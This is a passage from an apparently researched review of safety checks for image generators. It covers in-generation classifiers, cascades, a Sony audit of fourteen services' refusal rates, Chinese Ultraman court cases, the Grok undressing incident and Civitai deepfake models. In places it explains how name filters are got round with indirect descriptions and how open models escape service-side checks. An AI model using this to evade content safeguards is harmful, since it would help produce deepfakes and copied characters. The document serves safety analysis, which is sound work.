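"Safe" is the share of all requests that don't end in an unsafe picture, and blocked requests count as safe. "Disturbed" is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or changes so much that the picture no longer fits the prompt.

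InGuard is about as safe as the outer filter and interferes with far fewer harmless requests. However, the outer filter blocks prompts graded 3 or higher for pornography on a scale of 0 to 5, while InGuard edits those graded 3 or 4 and blocks only those graded 5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from editing prompts instead of refusing them, which an operator could also try with an ordinary text classifier.

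The safety rates also combine pornography, gore and characters, so they don't show how well the whole system protects characters. But the prompt classifier gave the correct character label for 98.2% to 98.8% of prompts, compared with 97.2% for the outer filter's text classifier. The labelled subjects included no real people, so the test provides little evidence about deepfakes of politicians or classmates.

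The test is also a fairly weak check on indirect prompts. It includes descriptions of lookalikes, such as a round blue robot animal without ears, and labels them as allowed. Across the 7,501 prompts that didn't ask for a protected character, each generator drew one of the five protected characters at most about five times. He and colleagues got many more characters from descriptions, but they wrote their descriptions to match the characters, while these lookalikes are meant to be different. The Alibaba team's automatic labeller also counted a picture as the character only if the match was near-perfect.

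Any prompt check can block requests that would have produced a safe picture anyway. InGuard's prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of such requests, depending on the generator. Many of these prompts did ask for something forbidden, but the generator didn't draw it. For example, one generator drew a recognisable Elsa in only 22% of the pictures whose prompts named her.

An uncertainty score could in principle be used to identify such requests and leave them unedited. But the check halfway through denoising is more direct, because it tests the picture itself for Elsa.

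### Reading the generator's early response

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, tested how early a classifier can recognise an unsafe request from the generator's own computation. Their method, CSTI, takes the two runs that guidance already makes at every step and compares them at a layer in the middle of the network:

$$D_t = H_t^{\text{prompt}} - H_t^{\text{empty}}$$

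Here $H_t$ is the layer's activity at step $t$. It has many channels, each with a value for every part of the picture. CSTI reduces each channel of $D_t$ to two numbers, the mean and the root mean square. The root mean square preserves responses that cancel out in the mean. For example, if a channel's values in two parts of the picture are 0.3 and −0.3, their mean is 0 but their root mean square is 0.3.

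CSTI records these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, compresses them and passes them to a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the results. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each generator and each kind of content, using 144 examples of that content and 256 harmless ones. None of the examples were adversarial prompts, which are designed to get past safeguards.

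They then tested CSTI on six sets of prompts, four of them adversarial. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts, the average shares of unsafe prompts caught were:

| Generator | Best prompt check | Best other in-generation check | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 40.3% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 40.3% | 87.1% | 94.8% |
| SDXL | 42.0% | 83.8% | 94.8% |
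| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 42.8% | 77.6% | 92.4% |
| Z-Image | 41.2% | 79.8% | 95.8% |

All three prompt checks scored lowest on prompts from I2P, which were collected from real use rather than designed to get past safeguards, so adversarial wording doesn't explain their poor results. The table doesn't show that every prompt check is this weak, because it covers only these three and not InGuard's.

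Using only the early signal at step 5, CSTI caught 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts. Combining all three steps raised the overall average to 94.5%. Stopping at step 15 cut the time spent on a blocked request by 61% to 72%. The average saving on a real service would be much smaller, because most requests are harmless and run to the end. Stopping 1% of requests would save less than 1% of the total time.

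The 5% false-alarm rate comes from only 300 harmless prompts, and Li and colleagues set the threshold on those same prompts. A tougher test used 1,600 harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones. After being adapted on 200 similar prompts, CSTI wrongly flagged 5.3% of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Those rates are decent for such a difficult set, but too high for a busy service to refuse every flagged prompt outright.

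Li and colleagues tested the method only on nudity and violence. It might extend to characters, since a name like "Pikachu" presumably produces a distinctive response too, but that needs testing. Covering 1,000 characters at 144 labelled examples each would require 144,000 examples, and the operator would have to retrain the classifiers for every new generator.

A single classifier for all forbidden content would be simpler but probably less accurate. *Keep It CALM* (2026) found that unsafe subjects are too varied to share one direction in a model's embeddings. A narrow definition of "unsafe" missed some unsafe subjects, and a broad one interfered with harmless prompts near the boundary.

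### What the labels add

CSTI starts from a signal very similar to the prediction difference used to detect memorised prompts. The memorisation detector keeps only the size of the difference, while CSTI keeps its pattern across channels and uses labels to learn which patterns matter.

Suppose the response has two channels. A request for nudity gives (3, 4) and a request for a beach gives (4, 3). Both have a size of 5, so no threshold on size can separate them. A linear classifier with weights of −1 and 1 can, because it gives the first a score of 1 and the second a score of −1. The program uses labelled examples to find those weights.

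Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, get some of this benefit without training a classifier. The operator names the unsafe concepts, and the program compares the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture with the direction in which each concept would push it:

$$P = \max_{j}\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t} \cos\big(\Delta_{\text{prompt}, t},\ \Delta_{j, t}\big)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{prompt}, t}$ is the prediction difference for the prompt at step $t$, $\Delta_{j, t}$ is the difference for concept $j$, and the sum covers the first 10 steps. In the two-channel example, if the direction for nudity is (0, 1), the request for nudity scores 0.8 and the beach prompt scores 0.6.

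SP-Guard uses the score to decide how strongly to steer the picture away from the concept. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 25% to 11% on one set of prompts and from 67% to 49% on a harder adversarial set. With an ordinary negative prompt, the shares were 15% and 57%. Yu and Moon didn't test the score as a filter that blocks requests, but the score shows that a list of names is enough to turn an unlabelled response into a measure of risk.

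Li and colleagues didn't compare CSTI with the size of the response alone, so it is still unclear how much of CSTI's accuracy depends on labels. Unsafe prompts might produce somewhat larger responses than harmless ones on average, but a size threshold would also flag memorised product photographs.

### Uncertainty as a trigger for a second check

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) notes that trained classifiers generalise poorly to risky content unlike their training data, a weakness that uncertainty might help with. The clearest measurements of this weakness come from language models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of Google's Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One simple classifier, trained only on short prompts, missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very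 long prompts.

A cascade can help with such errors by sending doubtful cases to a slower and better model. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a full language model. In one set-up, the language model handled 8% of requests, and the combination had a lower error rate than either part alone. Another set-up slightly outperformed the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

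The uncertainty here is the classifier's uncertainty about its own verdict, not a generator's uncertainty about what to draw. It is more relevant but still an imperfect trigger, because a classifier can be wrong with high confidence. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to damage someone's car. The fast classifier confidently labelled the conversation low-stakes. The request ranked 100th for uncertainty in a batch of 128, so the system didn't send it to the slower model, which would have corrected the mistake.

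They propose predicting the value of a second opinion directly:

$$v = P_{\text{slow}}(y) - P_{\text{fast}}(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability that each model gives to the correct label $y$. If the fast classifier gives it 0.2 and the slow model gives it 0.9, $v$ is 0.7 and the slow model is worth consulting. If both give it 0.5, $v$ is zero, even though the fast classifier is as uncertain as it can be. The correct label is unknown for a live request, so Pona and colleagues trained another small model on labelled examples to predict $v$.

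With up to 35% of requests going to a strong but slow model, this trigger raised AUROC by 4.0 percentage points and accuracy by 2.8 points compared with uncertainty. Uncertainty was still useful, because in all four datasets the requests it selected benefited more from the slow model than the average request did.

Cascades also work for pictures and video, at least for saving time. *SPOT* (2026) searches for safer versions of a prompt. It scores them quickly from the text alone and uses a vision-language model only for the final check, which cut the average time per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 1.93 to 0.38 seconds. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025), a video-moderation system in live use, has a fast first stage that removes 97.5% of the traffic before a slower model examines the rest.

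Neither system is triggered by the generator's uncertainty, and there appears to be no published experiment measuring what that signal would add. It may add little, because the generator's uncertainty may be low on the requests that the classifier misses, as with the misspelled "Mickey Mouse".

A test would not be hard to run. CSTI catches about 94.5% of unsafe prompts, so it would miss about 55 out of 1,000. If a random 10% of the requests that pass were sent to a slower check, they would include five or six of those 55. Requests selected by the generator's uncertainty would have to include clearly more than that. They would also have to include more than the same number selected by the classifier's own uncertainty, which the operator already has.

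## An audit of fourteen image generators in use

InGuard and CSTI tested their own classifiers on open models. Hoag and colleagues at Sony instead tested generators that people already use, including eleven private services that they could examine only as customers. They ran the tests in March 2026 and published the results in July.

Sony has an interest in the outcome because it owns characters of the kind tested, such as Aloy, the heroine of its *Horizon* games.

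### Prompts and measures

The audit covers 201 subjects in five categories: celebrities, superheroes and villains, other comic and cartoon characters, video-game characters, and company logos. For each subject there are nine prompts, which makes 1,809 in total:

- One gives only the name and a short label, such as "A depiction of Wonder Woman (comic superhero/villain - DC Comics)".
- Two add a description of up to 60 words to the name.
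- Two are descriptions of about 30 words without the name.
- Two are descriptions of about 60 words without the name.
- Two are lists of up to 50 keywords without the name.

So a third of the prompts name the subject and the rest are indirect.

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a service declines on content grounds. The recognisable rate is the share that produce a picture in which a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, recognises a protected character, a famous person or a logo. Both are shares of all prompts, so a service that refuses 20 prompts out of 100 and draws something recognisable for 40 of the other 80 has a recognisable rate of 40%, although half of its pictures are recognisable.

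### Results by model

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%.

| Generator | Refused | Recognisable | Drawn, but nothing recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (open) | 0% | 34% | 66% |
| PixArt-Σ (open) | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open) | 0% | 44% | 56% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 41% | 58% |
| Stable Image Core | 1% | 42% | 57% |
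| Stable Image Ultra | 1% | 38% | 61% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% | 46% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% | 50% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% | 71% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% | 44% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% | 33% |

(Stable Diffusion 3.5 counts as private here because Hoag and colleagues used it through Amazon's paid platform.)

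The open models refused nothing, and their average recognisable rate was 38%, surprisingly close to the private models' 33%. Some of the private models may draw better, which would hide part of the effect of their filters.

The three strictest services produce recognisable characters at some of the lowest rates, but DALL·E 3 does about as well while refusing far less. For 71% of the prompts, it produced an image with no recognisable character. OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 lists five safeguards, and Hoag and colleagues found that it specifically mentions intellectual property for only one of them, prompt rewriting. Rewriting would produce this pattern of few refusals and few characters, so a refusal rate can understate how much a service does to prevent copying.

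### Do the filters depend on names?

The three strictest services each refused about 80% of prompts that named the subject. Most of the prompts they accepted were for logos, so the refusal rate for people and characters was close to 100%. Adding a long description to the name made no difference, so the filters can evidently find a name in a longer text.

The audit's overall rates make it possible to work out how often each service refused indirect prompts. For Gen-4, if $x$ is that rate,

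$$31\% = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 80\% + \tfrac{2}{3}\,x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x \approx 7\%$$

The same calculation gives:

| | Refused when named | Refused when only described |
|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 | about 80% | about 35% |
| Nova Canvas | about 80% | about 16% |
| Gen-4 Image | about 80% | about 7% |
| Average of all fourteen | about 21% | 7–8% |

(Hoag and colleagues put the gap for the three strict services at two to five times. That fits Amazon's two models, but for Gen-4 it is more like twelve.)

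A name filter can miss many copied characters. Gen-4 refused almost every prompt that named a superhero, but it produced a recognisable picture from 43% of the 60-word descriptions of superheroes.

Titan, by contrast, refused 66% of the same descriptions, so it must be using something other than a list of names. Its refusal rate for indirect prompts also rose from 29% for 30-word descriptions to 42% for 60-word ones. Either the longer text contained more that triggered a classifier, or it produced better likenesses and an output check caught them.

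Across all fourteen generators, about 50% of named prompts and 27% to 28% of indirect ones produced something recognisable. Naming a character is still the more reliable way to get it on most services, because they seldom refuse names.

The indirect prompts are more specific than "videogame, plumber" from the earlier laboratory study. The description of Wonder Woman mentions a tiara, a lasso and her Amazonian heritage, and the one for Apple's logo mentions a technology company with headquarters in California. Few people would write either by accident, so the results are more informative about users who avoid a name than about users who produce a character unintentionally. Llama 3.1 8B, the language model that wrote the descriptions, also made mistakes, such as giving Wonder Woman golden hair, which may have lowered the recognisable rate.

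### Superheroes, logos and celebrities

The categories differ a great deal. These are the averages over all fourteen generators for 60-word descriptions:

| | Refused | Recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 15% | 48% |
| Other comic and cartoon characters | 9% | 27% |
| Video-game characters | 8% | 28% |
| Logos | 2% | 31% |
| Celebrities | 6% | 8% |

Logos come out recognisable about as often as cartoon characters, but the services rarely refuse them. With named prompts included, the three strictest services refused only 1% to 2% of logo prompts, compared with roughly 30% to 70% in the other categories. But DALL·E 3 refused logos more than anything else, at 24%. These differences look like choices by the companies, which a measure of what a generator can draw would not predict.

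For celebrities, the low recognisable rate has little to do with refusals. Hoag and colleagues print sample results for three subjects, each with four prompts on all fourteen generators:

| | Refused | Recognisable | Drawn, but not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder Woman | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Apple logo | 4 | 34 | 18 |
| Daniel Craig | 7 | 19 | 30 |

The description of Craig gives him short dark hair, blue eyes, a strong jawline and sometimes stubble. That fits thousands of men, so the aleatoric uncertainty is high and nothing in the description points a generator to Craig in particular. A description of a superhero's costume narrows the possibilities much more. The developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces in the output, and the audit can't separate these explanations.

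For celebrities, Nano Banana refused 39% of the 30-word descriptions and 34% of the 60-word ones, but only 4% of the keyword lists. Perhaps its filter reacts to sentences that seem to describe a real person. However, Nano Banana is the only service whose refusals Hoag and colleagues had to infer from an error marked "unknown", because it has no separate code for blocked content.

### Famous and less famous subjects

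The average refusal rate was only 1.2 times as high for the more famous half of the subjects as for the less famous half, while the recognisable rate was 1.7 times as high. Hoag and colleagues had expected a much larger difference in refusals, because a company that writes a list of forbidden names will probably start with the best-known ones.

Refusal rates of about 13% for famous subjects and 11% for the others would fit those ratios and the overall averages, if about 43% and 25% of requests produced a recognisable picture. Of the pictures the services drew, about 49% of those for famous subjects would then be recognisable, compared with 28% for the others.

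Less famous subjects escape refusal a little more often, which would make more of them recognisable, so refusals can't explain why fewer are. Either the generators draw them less well or Qwen3-VL fails to recognise them. The first is likely, because Verma and colleagues found a link between the number of training images and the quality of imitations. The second probably contributes too, because Qwen3-VL also learned from a limited set of pictures. People who know the minor characters could settle this by looking at the images.

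None of the subjects is truly obscure, because they must have appeared in Llama 3.1 8B's training data often enough for the model to suggest them. The audit therefore provides little evidence about minor characters, for whom a name list and a vision-language model are both most likely to fail.

Subjects from East and Southeast Asia had about the same refusal and recognisable rates, on average, as those from North America and Europe.

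### What an outside test can't settle

When a service refuses a prompt, it returns only a notice that the content was blocked. The cause could be a word list, a classifier that read the prompt or a check on the finished picture. In principle, the service could also have blocked the content for violence or nudity, although Hoag and colleagues found nothing explicit in their prompts.

The three Stability AI services have nearly identical refusal rates in every category, for example 5% for the 60-word descriptions of cartoon characters and 3% for those of video-game characters. Their pictures presumably differ, so the simplest explanation is that they share a check on the prompt text.

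The judge, Qwen3-VL, is a bigger problem. It was right on 67.7% of a separate set of 14,809 labelled pictures, with an F1 of 71.3%. Those two figures imply that it marked the subject as present in about 86% of the pictures that contained it and about 48% of those that didn't.

The 48% false-alarm rate is probably too high. The labels record whether a picture shows one particular subject, but Qwen3-VL was asked whether it shows any protected subject at all. If a web search for Batman returned a picture of Superman, a correct yes would count as an error. In the audit itself, Qwen3-VL said yes to fewer than 40% of the pictures, so its false-alarm rate there must be lower than 48%. Nobody labelled those pictures by hand, so how much lower is unknown. Qwen3-VL may well be stricter about ordinary faces than about people dressed as superheroes.

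The audit counts a yes even when Qwen3-VL names a different subject from the one in the prompt, so the exact rates deserve some scepticism. Comparisons between services are more reliable because every service was given the same prompts and assessed by the same judge.

Two features of the prompts may have raised the refusal rates. The named prompts include labels such as "DC Comics", which give a filter extra clues. A language model wrote the descriptions, which may make them easier for another language model to detect.

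Hoag and colleagues say that a recognisable picture is not a legal finding. A court would ask whether the picture is substantially similar to the protected work.

### What developers say about their own checks

The audit is already out of date for some companies. OpenAI has released two newer versions of its image generator since March, and both have system cards, which are public documents about a model's risks and safeguards.

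OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, is unusually informative because it separates the prompt check from the image check. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures in categories such as violence and sexual content, and an automated grader found 685 pictures that broke the rules. The company then measured how many of them each check would have caught:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
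|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |

In thinking mode, the system reasons about the request before drawing and often turns a forbidden request into a harmless one. Only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. The rule-breaking pictures from thinking mode were harder to catch, especially with the prompt check, which missed more than half of them.

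The prompt check is still useful. In standard mode, it caught 60 pictures that the image check missed, while the image check caught 129 that the prompt check missed.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, in the newer version, a language model replaces the text classifiers at the first stage of checks. It also warns that more realistic pictures could make deepfakes more convincing. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models that the card covers, 1.09% of the adversarial prompts led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The rate was 1.64% for a category that combines fabricated pictures of real people with religious figures and attempts to trick the system, but the card gives no figure for real people alone.

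Neither card mentions copyrighted characters or uncertainty as a signal, and neither gives a general rate of false alarms on harmless requests. OpenAI could be using uncertainty without saying so, but every check the cards describe compares a request or a picture with a policy.

According to Hoag and colleagues' summary, Google's guidelines for Imagen state that safeguards for celebrities operate on both the prompt and the picture. In the audit, however, Imagen 3 and 4 refused no more than about 5% of celebrity prompts. They exceeded that rate only for superheroes. Google may rely on measures that don't show up as refusals, such as changing the face. Even so, Imagen 4 drew a recognisable celebrity for 20% of the 60-word descriptions, the highest rate of any generator tested.

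Policies on public figures also change. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* describes how OpenAI relaxed its refusals when it launched a new image generator.

### Chinese courts on keyword filters

Courts in China have ruled on what a service must do when people use it to draw a protected character. In the first case, in February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) found the operator of an image service liable for copying and adapting Ultraman, the hero of a long-running Japanese television series.

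The judgment calls the service "Tab", a pseudonym. Tab bought its image generation from another company. After Ultraman's Chinese licensee sued, Tab blocked "Ultraman" and phrases containing it. Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* explains that this wasn't enough, because users could still get a picture of Tiga, one of the Ultraman characters, by typing "Tiga".

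The court ordered Tab to go further and ensure that users who enter Ultraman-related prompts in the normal way no longer receive pictures substantially similar to the protected works, according to Beijing East IP's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable Of Copyright Infringement* (2024). This standard applies to the picture, so adding "Tiga" to the word list might not satisfy it. Comparing every finished picture with Ultraman's appearance would comply more directly. It is less clear whether a description of a red and silver giant would count as an Ultraman-related prompt used normally.

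Tab had to pay damages mainly because of three failures of reasonable care, rather than its weak filter. KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, a law firm's commentary, lists them: Tab had no complaints channel, didn't warn users about other people's rights and didn't label its pictures as AI-generated. The court counted the filter in Tab's favour when it set the damages at RMB 10,000 (about $1,400), far below the RMB 300,000 that the licensee wanted. It refused to order the deletion of training images because Tab hadn't trained the model.

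A second Ultraman case, in Hangzhou, involved a platform where users could train and share LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt a generator to a particular subject or style. Some of these LoRAs produced images of Ultraman. The Hangzhou Internet Court found the platform liable in September 2024 for contributing to its users' infringement, and an appeal court upheld the decision that December. The platform had to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs, take measures to prevent further infringement, and pay RMB 30,000.

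Part of the court's reasoning is close to treating low uncertainty as a warning sign. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, the court contrasted the usual randomness of AI pictures with the stable results of an Ultraman LoRA. It reasoned that the platform should have foreseen the infringement because the add-on reliably reproduced the character. This was one factor among several. The platform had also promoted the LoRAs on its homepage, in a category called "IP Works", and made money from memberships. It started blocking content only after the lawsuit, which the court took as evidence that it could have acted earlier.

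In November 2025, by contrast, a Shanghai court cleared another platform. The court instead ordered a user who had trained and published LoRAs of Medusa, a character from the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, to pay RMB 50,000, according to OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). According to a summary of the case, *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the court cleared the platform because it had warned its users, set up a complaints process, promptly removed the infringing models and updated its screening. In May 2026, MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reported that a Shanghai court had upheld a ruling that matches this one.

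In *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, the lawyers Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) conclude from the three cases that platforms have no general duty to screen prompts in advance, but that blocking prompts and filtering keywords count as evidence of reasonable care. Their conclusion fits the two LoRA platforms better than it fits Tab, which the court held directly liable for pictures its own service produced. An imperfect filter can therefore help a platform that responds quickly to complaints. But once a court has found that a service copies a particular character, it may order the operator to prevent those pictures in response to any ordinary request, however users phrase it.

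## Incident reports and market studies of deepfakes

Hoag and colleagues tested image generation services using text prompts alone and found that a description of a celebrity seldom produced anyone recognisable. Someone who wants a deepfake can avoid this problem by uploading a photograph of the person for editing, or by using a model already trained on pictures of that person.

### Where the likeness comes from

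An image editor takes a photograph and an instruction. The photograph supplies the face, pose and background, so the user only has to type what should change. For example, "Make her hair red" is a complete request, even though it doesn't name the woman and describes only her hair.

If $Y$ is the finished picture, $P$ the prompt and $X$ the uploaded photograph, then

$$H(Y \mid P, X) \le H(Y \mid P)$$

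where $H$ is entropy, the measure of spread used earlier for clarifying questions. On average, knowing the photograph reduces the uncertainty about the result or leaves it unchanged. It never adds any. Without a photograph, "put her in a bikini" fits millions of different women, so a score based on the prompt alone could be high. With one it fits a single woman, and a score based on both inputs should be low. But the same is true of "make her hair red", so neither score separates the harmful request from the harmless one.

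A text classifier does better here because the two instructions use different words. It still can't settle every case, because a swimwear shop might type the same words about a photograph of a model it has hired, and an illustrator might type them about a cartoon.

Unlike a service that works only from text, a service that edits photographs has both the original and the result. It can therefore check, without recognising the person, whether an edit removed their clothes, but it can't tell whether they agreed to it.

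Fine-tuning puts the likeness into the model itself. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is the matrix of weights in one layer, and $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner matrices. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If $B$ is 1,000 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 1,000, together they hold only 16,000. Because it is so small, a LoRA takes few computing resources to train and is easy to share.

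After the training, a short prompt with the person's name can be enough to produce her likeness. The modified model has learned her appearance much as an ordinary model has learned Mickey Mouse's, so its epistemic uncertainty about her should be low.

### The Grok incident

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and has built it into his social network, X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature that could alter photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users typed requests such as "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes", according to SpaceDaily. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that many of the photographs were ordinary ones people had posted online.

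Even a simple word list could have caught "remove her clothes", so the incident is better evidence that Grok lacked a working check than that such requests are hard to detect.

The most detailed estimate of scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. A table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. The same proportions across all 4.6 million pictures give about 3 million sexualised ones, including about 23,000 that appear to show children.

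The larger figure has a small margin of error, about 1% for a sample of this size. The estimate for children is based on only 101 pictures, so its 95% confidence interval is wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of "sexualised" matters more, because CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. Some of the adults may have consented and some may not exist, which often can't be determined from the picture alone. A picture of a child that an analyst classed as sexualised may also not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

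The New York Times published a lower figure of at least 1.8 million over nine days, counting only images of women. heise online's *Analyses* describes this figure as a conservative reading of the data. According to Newswav, almost two million of the pictures in CCDH's estimate showed women, so the two estimates are fairly close for women.

A third study, by the research group AI Forensics, used 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those showed women, Computer Weekly reports.

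On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying users, without restricting what they could request. On 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people, but these had gaps. *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that X promised to stop the practice in places where it is illegal, and Engadget noted that the standalone Grok app reportedly still undressed real people.

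In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated pictures still available on the Grok platform. A filter on new requests does not remove pictures already published there.

Several countries banned Grok. In Britain, the online safety regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's new measures but kept the investigation open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as still open, with no finding. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It set aside the questions about children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault in its age restrictions that had little to do with Grok.

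The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and had not reached a decision by early December. The Act requires X to assess the risks of its service, but according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of X's three annual reports mentions Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way.

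### Downloadable models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted models instead of pictures. They started with Civitai, a site where people share and tag image models. In an initial check, they found that models tagged "Celebrity" are almost always meant to produce lifelike pictures of an identifiable person, so they collected every model with that tag up to December 2024.

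"Deepfakes on Demand" counted 34,439 publicly downloadable models made to generate images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads per model. Four in five were LoRAs, small files that adapt an existing image generator.

For a closer look, the team searched Civitai and Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, for variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux. They left out rarely downloaded models and judged the remaining 15,349 by name and description. These are the models that target a real person:

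| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux variants | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

About 96% of these models depict women, judging by the models' names. Among the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models on Civitai, 97 depict women, mainly actors and musicians.

Some of the people depicted are barely public figures. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models carry an Instagram tag, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Some uploaders said they had used as few as 20 pictures, far below the imitation threshold for a model's initial training. One tutorial advertised that training took 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

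The share of these models intended for sexual pictures is harder to estimate. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" but only 0.2% as "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't test the models by generating pictures.

The count leaves out models without the tag and models that people train but don't share. Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of deepfakes, since someone who downloads a model may never use it or may make thousands of pictures with it. The data is two years old, which is a long time in a market where uploads had reached almost 2,400 a month.

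For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including about one in six of the women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography.

That headline figure combines different categories. The sites hosted manipulated sexual pictures of eight members, all women. Another category, with 22 members, consists of "gateway" pages, which link to an undressing tool next to the member's biography or portrait. The tool can take the likeness from the portrait, so its generator doesn't need the ability that Franchi and colleagues tested, which is drawing a politician by name.

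### How far a service's checks reach

A company that runs a generator on its own servers controls the code that handles every request. Someone who runs an open model at home controls that code instead, and can remove the safety checks or choose software without them. Hawkins and colleagues say filters are often ineffective for open models for this reason. A check based on a word list, a trained classifier or even a perfect measure of uncertainty would have the same problem.

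Developers can also leave sexual material or photographs of well-known people out of the training data. Users can't undo this by deleting a filter, but fine-tuning can put much of the material back.

The sites that distribute models still have some control. Civitai bans models that make photorealistic pictures of children, and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues found no models for photorealistic pictures of children on the site. They also found far fewer deepfake models on Hugging Face than on Civitai. Hugging Face prohibits content published without the consent of the people it shows, while Civitai's rules were looser and dealt mainly with the pictures displayed on the site. The two sites also attract different users, so the rules may explain only part of the difference.

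Checks on large services are still useful. People had been able to download open models since 2022, yet sexualised pictures flooded X within days of Grok becoming able to generate them there. This suggests that convenience matters a great deal, and that a refusal on a popular service would stop many people who wouldn't bother to set up a model at home. The contrast is partly due to measurement, because researchers could count Grok's public pictures but can't count those people make privately. Hawkins and colleagues also say that output filters often make non-consensual pictures harder to create with closed models. In the audit by Hoag and colleagues, the strictest services refused nearly every request that named a celebrity.

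However, a user who meets a refusal doesn't need technical skill to go elsewhere. The leading "nudification" websites, which undress people in uploaded photographs, had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including more than six million from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Checks on large services probably prevent much casual misuse, but some of it will move to sites like these, and visitor numbers can't show how much.

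These counts also cannot measure how accurate a filter is. Suppose a service produces 3 million forbidden pictures. If its filter stopped another 1 million forbidden requests, it caught 25% of them. If it stopped 30 million, it caught 91%. Outsiders can count the same number of pictures in both cases. Calculating the false-alarm rate would also require the number of harmless requests and how many of them the filter refused.

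A fall in harmful pictures after a new restriction would also be ambiguous, because the filter might be working, or users might have lost interest or switched to another app. The company's logs could help separate these explanations if someone labelled a sample of both refused and accepted requests. The Oxford figures are even less informative about filters because they contain no prompts.

### What the law requires of services

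The main laws in the US, the EU and Britain intervene at different points, and none of the four below specifically requires a prompt check:

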